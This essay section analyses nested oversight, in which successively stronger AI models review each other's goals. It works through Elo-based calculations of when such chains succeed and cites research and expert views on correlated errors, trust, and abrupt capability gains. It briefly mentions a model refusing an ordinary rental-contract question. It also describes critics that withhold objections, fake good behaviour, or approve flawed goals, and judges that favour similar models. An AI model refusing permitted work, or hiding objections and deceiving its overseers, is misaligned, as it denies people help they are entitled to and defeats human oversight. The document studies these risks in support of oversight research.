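Even with helpers or a debate, a weak critic has to judge a system far more capable than itself. Nested oversight replaces this large gap in capability with several small ones. A trusted model reviews the goals of a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted model for the next review, until one is capable enough to review the health system.

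A chain could in principle find flaws that a weak critic can't, such as the migraine drug hiding the early symptoms of heart disease, because a critic nearly as capable as the health system might discover them. But every review on the way up has to succeed. If six reviews each have an independent 90% chance of success, all six will succeed only 53% of the time.

### When a chain beats a single review

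Engels and colleagues extended their Elo model to work out how many steps are best. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final system, and let $d$ be the gap in their ratings at the task itself. Developers divide $\Delta$ into $n$ equal steps. At step $j$, counting from 0, the overseer's rating at the task is $G_j$ and the overseen model's is $H_j$:

$$G_j = \frac{j\, m_G \Delta}{n} \qquad\qquad H_j = d - m_H \Delta + \frac{(j+1)\, m_H \Delta}{n}$$

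Here $m_G$ and $m_H$ are the slopes of the overseer's and the overseen model's lines, and all ratings are relative to the first overseer's, so $G_0 = 0$. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}$$

If both slopes are 1, the overseen model's advantage is the same at every step, namely $d - \Delta + \Delta/n$.

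If the general gap is 500 points and the task gap is 300, a direct review gives the stronger system a 300-point advantage, so the overseer succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, the stronger model's advantage at each step is $300 - 500 + 250 = 50$ points. The overseer then has a 43% chance at each step and an 18% chance of succeeding at both. With three steps, the overseer has a 33-point advantage at each step, but it must succeed at all three, and the chance of that is 16%.

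If the general gap is 1,000 and the task gap is 0, a direct review is an even match and succeeds 50% of the time. With six steps, the overseer leads by 833 points at each step, wins each one 99.2% of the time, and has a 95% chance of winning all six.

| Steps | General gap 500, task gap 300 | General gap 1,000, task gap 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 90% |
| 3 | 16% | 94% |
| 6 | 8% | 95% |
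| 20 | 0.2% | 92% |

The chain works better across the wider gap because the overseer has a larger lead $A$ over an opponent of equal general ability. When both slopes are 1, $A = \Delta - d$, which is 200 points in the left column and 1,000 in the right. Shorter steps bring the two sides closer in ability, so the overseer's lead at each step approaches $A$ but never exceeds it. An overseer with a 200-point lead wins only 76% of the time, so a long chain almost always includes a failure. With a 1,000-point lead, it wins 99.7% of the time.

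If the overseer has no lead over an equal, a chain is less likely to succeed than a direct review. Let $y = 10^{\Delta/(400n)}$, where $\Delta$ is the general gap and $n$ is the number of steps. A direct review succeeds with probability $1/(1+y^n)$ and the chain with probability $1/(1+y)^n$. Multiplying out $(1+y)^n$ gives $1 + y^n$ plus other positive terms, so the chain's probability is always lower. A small lead may not be enough to change this. At a general gap of 500 points, two steps are better than one only if the lead is more than about 112 points.

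Engels and colleagues show that when the gap $\Delta$ in general rating is very large, the best number of steps approaches $\Delta \ln(10)/400$, or one step for every 174 points. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where general ability helps overseers more than their opponents, the best number of steps rises as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a limited range of gaps, and one step is best beyond that range.

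Nobody has measured how much advantage an overseer has over an equally capable system when critiquing its goals. The overseer may have some advantage, since it needs to find only one harmful plan to refute a goal, and a sincere system isn't trying to hide anything. But models have trouble spotting omissions, which is a reason to expect a smaller advantage.

A 95% success rate is also poor by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention a US limit for nuclear reactors of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. For a chain across a 1,000-point gap to fail only once in 10,000 attempts, the overseer would need a lead of about 2,080 points, enough to lose to an equally capable system only about once in 160,000 attempts. Developers would also have to repeat the process for later systems, and if each needed a chain with a 95% chance of success, the chance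 of at least one failure would reach about 50% after 14 systems.

### Do the reviews fail independently?

These calculations multiply the chances together, which assumes that each review is independent of the others. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they acknowledge that in a real chain the steps could depend on one another in ways that make errors either worse or milder.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for the overlap expected by chance. They found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

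Similar mistakes don't necessarily make a chain less likely to succeed. Suppose anything that makes one of the six reviews in the 1,000-point example fail would make them all fail. The chance that every review succeeds then rises from 95% to 99.2%, because the chain has one chance to fail instead of six separate ones.

A shared blind spot is as harmful in a chain as in a group of critics reading the same goal. If every goal in a chain has the same flaw and each of six critics has a 30% chance of missing it, all six will miss it only 0.07% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they share the blind spot.

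Similar mistakes can also make each review harder. A critic that makes the same mistakes as the model it reviews has a smaller lead over it, and a judge that favours models like itself has an even smaller one. If the overseer's lead in the 1,000-point Elo example fell from 1,000 to 500, the best possible chain would succeed only 44% of the time.

A chain built from one company's successive models would probably be the most prone to inherited blind spots. Transformer points out that models that help shape the next generation will pass on their own. It compares the process to the telephone game, in which an instruction to check work carefully could become an instruction to make the work look carefully checked.

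Alternating between model families should reduce this problem, but the trend Goel and colleagues found suggests it would help least near the top of the chain, where the models are most capable. Their results date from early 2025 and don't come from a chain of reviews, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Is a model with a safe goal a good critic?

When a model passes review, the previous critic has found nothing wrong with its stated goal. To be the next critic, the model must also be good at finding flaws and willing to report them.

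Suppose a model in the middle of the chain says its goal is "to help officials reduce illness, judged by the health service's records". The critic below it has never considered how illnesses get into the records, so it approves the goal. The middle model then reviews the health system's goal. It can work out that ending cancer screening would lower the number of recorded illnesses, but it reports no problem because the goal the first critic approved counts that as an improvement.

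The damage from one bad approval depends on how the flawed model behaves as a critic. Suppose again that half of all proposed goals are flawed and that a critic with a sound goal rejects 90% of flawed goals and 10% of sound ones, so the first approved model has a 10% chance of having a flawed goal. If models with flawed goals approve a random half of the goals they review, the chance of a flaw after six reviews is about 17%. If they instead approve every flawed goal and reject every sound one, it is 47%. A critic whose goal rests on a wrong definition of illness would probably behave more like the second kind, at least when reviewing goals that share the error.

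Good behaviour in one kind of work may not carry over to another. Irving told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022, which was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided them in its answers but would readily write horribly racist poems. Similarly, a model that critiques computer code frankly could still be a poor critic of health policy.

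Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he doesn't think developers should rely on that. When he asked Claude Fable about a rental contract, it refused to help because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack.

Developers could therefore use planted flaws to test each model as a critic before it reviews the next one. The middle model in the example would still pass unless somebody thought to plant a flaw about how illness gets recorded.

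### Trust that depends on weakness

If people trust the first model in a chain only because it is weak, that reason applies less and less to the later models, which are chosen for being stronger. At some point developers have to rely instead on evidence about a model's motives, and much of that evidence will be the previous model's approval.

One assessment shows that trust in current models depends largely on their being weak. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

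If Anthropic used those models as the first critics in a chain, METR's conclusion would support trusting them not to cause a catastrophe. It would give much less support to trusting the next generation, which would be more capable. It also would not rule out that the current models withhold objections.

Developers can restrict a stronger critic's access to limit the direct harm it could do. But people would still act on its reviews, and the stronger the critic, the less able they would be to tell whether it had withheld something.

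### How far up does a chain have to go?

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hopes that people won't have to supervise every step up to superintelligence. According to Transformer, he doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He thinks it is much easier to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it well more than they trust themselves. That model could then work out how to align its successors.

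This chain is shorter than the one in the Elo calculation, and people can still check much of the work at the level where it stops. Leike also has some evidence for his view, as he says frontier models have become more aligned with each generation. But he conceded in January that alignment research is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, says in the same article that good behaviour in chatbots is very little evidence about how more capable models will behave when they work independently.

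Paul Christiano, who helped to devise both amplification and debate, also expects AI systems to do much of the work. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find the solution while AI capabilities are growing explosively. If so, a chain of reviews might have to stay reliable for only a few steps, until one of the models found a better method. People would then have to decide whether that method was sound, with help from the model that proposed it.

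Carlsmith sets out what it would take to be justified in trusting such a model. He is concerned with rogue behaviour and proposes four conditions:

1. The model follows instructions in safe situations, where going rogue couldn't succeed, and developers can accurately judge whether it is doing so.
2. It isn't faking this good behaviour to mislead them.
3. Developers understand how models generalise well enough to be confident that it will also follow instructions in the dangerous situations it will actually face.
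4. Its instructions in those situations rule out going rogue.

He thinks the first three are deep challenges, and that a key open question for the first is whether scalable oversight is viable. A chain of reviews could help with that, because a stronger reviewer can judge more complicated behaviour. It would help less with the third condition, because no critic can observe what a model would do in a situation too dangerous to test. Each step up the chain makes this harder, because a more capable model could do serious harm in more situations, so fewer are safe to test.

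### Would good behaviour last all the way up?

Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, thinks that a model close enough to good behaviour may help train its successors to behave even better, so that small errors shrink with each generation. He thinks the errors may grow if the model isn't close enough or the training method is wrong. He told 80,000 Hours that a perfectly aligned superintelligence could probably supervise its own training if time ran backwards. Developers have to start with the weaker models, and he says "We just don't know" whether that works.

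Irving's main worry is a sudden change at about the level of human ability, because people can tell whether a model's work is good only below that level. The Elo model instead assumes that skill at oversight rises in a straight line, so a 174-point step is no harder just above human level than just below it. If Irving is right, developers could have a perfect record up to human level and learn little from it about the next step.

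Irving says that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. According to Irving, Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is far more pessimistic than Irving. The two debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes in August 2026 (*Transcript*, gustaf, 2026). Yudkowsky said at the start that he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

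The year before, Yudkowsky had helped write *The Problem*, a fuller statement of MIRI's case. In it, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals, and that these will very probably be the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if such systems are built with anything like the field's current understanding and methods.

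Abrupt progress is a particular problem for nested oversight, because a chain needs models at intermediate levels and enough time to review each one. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If other abilities improve as abruptly, the intermediate models may exist only briefly, or one generation may skip several of the steps that developers had planned.

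The Go example shows that the size of each step depends on how quickly companies improve their models, though Go is a narrow game with a clear winner, and general ability may not rise so abruptly. *Being Against Handoverism* describes a related proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI monitoring and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. According to the post, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

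### What evidence could settle the disagreement?

More good behaviour from models below human level would support Leike's hope, but it would do little to reassure Irving, who thinks the change comes later. The strongest evidence against Leike's position would be alignment research by a model that looked right to the people checking it but later turned out to be badly wrong. That would suggest people can't judge when a model is more trustworthy than they are.

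Carlsmith's third condition suggests a different test, in which researchers could study a model only in a limited set of safe situations, predict how it would behave in very different but equally safe ones, and then check their predictions. A long run of accurate predictions, across several generations of models, would be better evidence than good behaviour alone, because it would show that researchers understood what caused the behaviour.

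Irving wants small experiments that reproduce the obstacles he expects above human level, and mathematical models of those obstacles. To test a chain of reviews, researchers could have a series of existing models review one another's health goals, let people who know little about medicine make the final decision, and have specialists check the result. They could then compare the chain with a direct review by the weakest model. This would measure how large the overseers' lead is and whether the reviews fail together. The evidence would be more convincing if the chain still caught flaws that the non-specialists could not recognise without help.

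Even a successful experiment of this kind might not persuade Yudkowsky much, because his claim in the debate is partly about institutions. A method that works in a laboratory will help only if companies use it while competing with one another and stop when a review fails. Evidence that they would do so has to come from how companies and governments behave, such as whether a company holds back a profitable model because the weaker model reviewing it found a flaw that nobody could fix.
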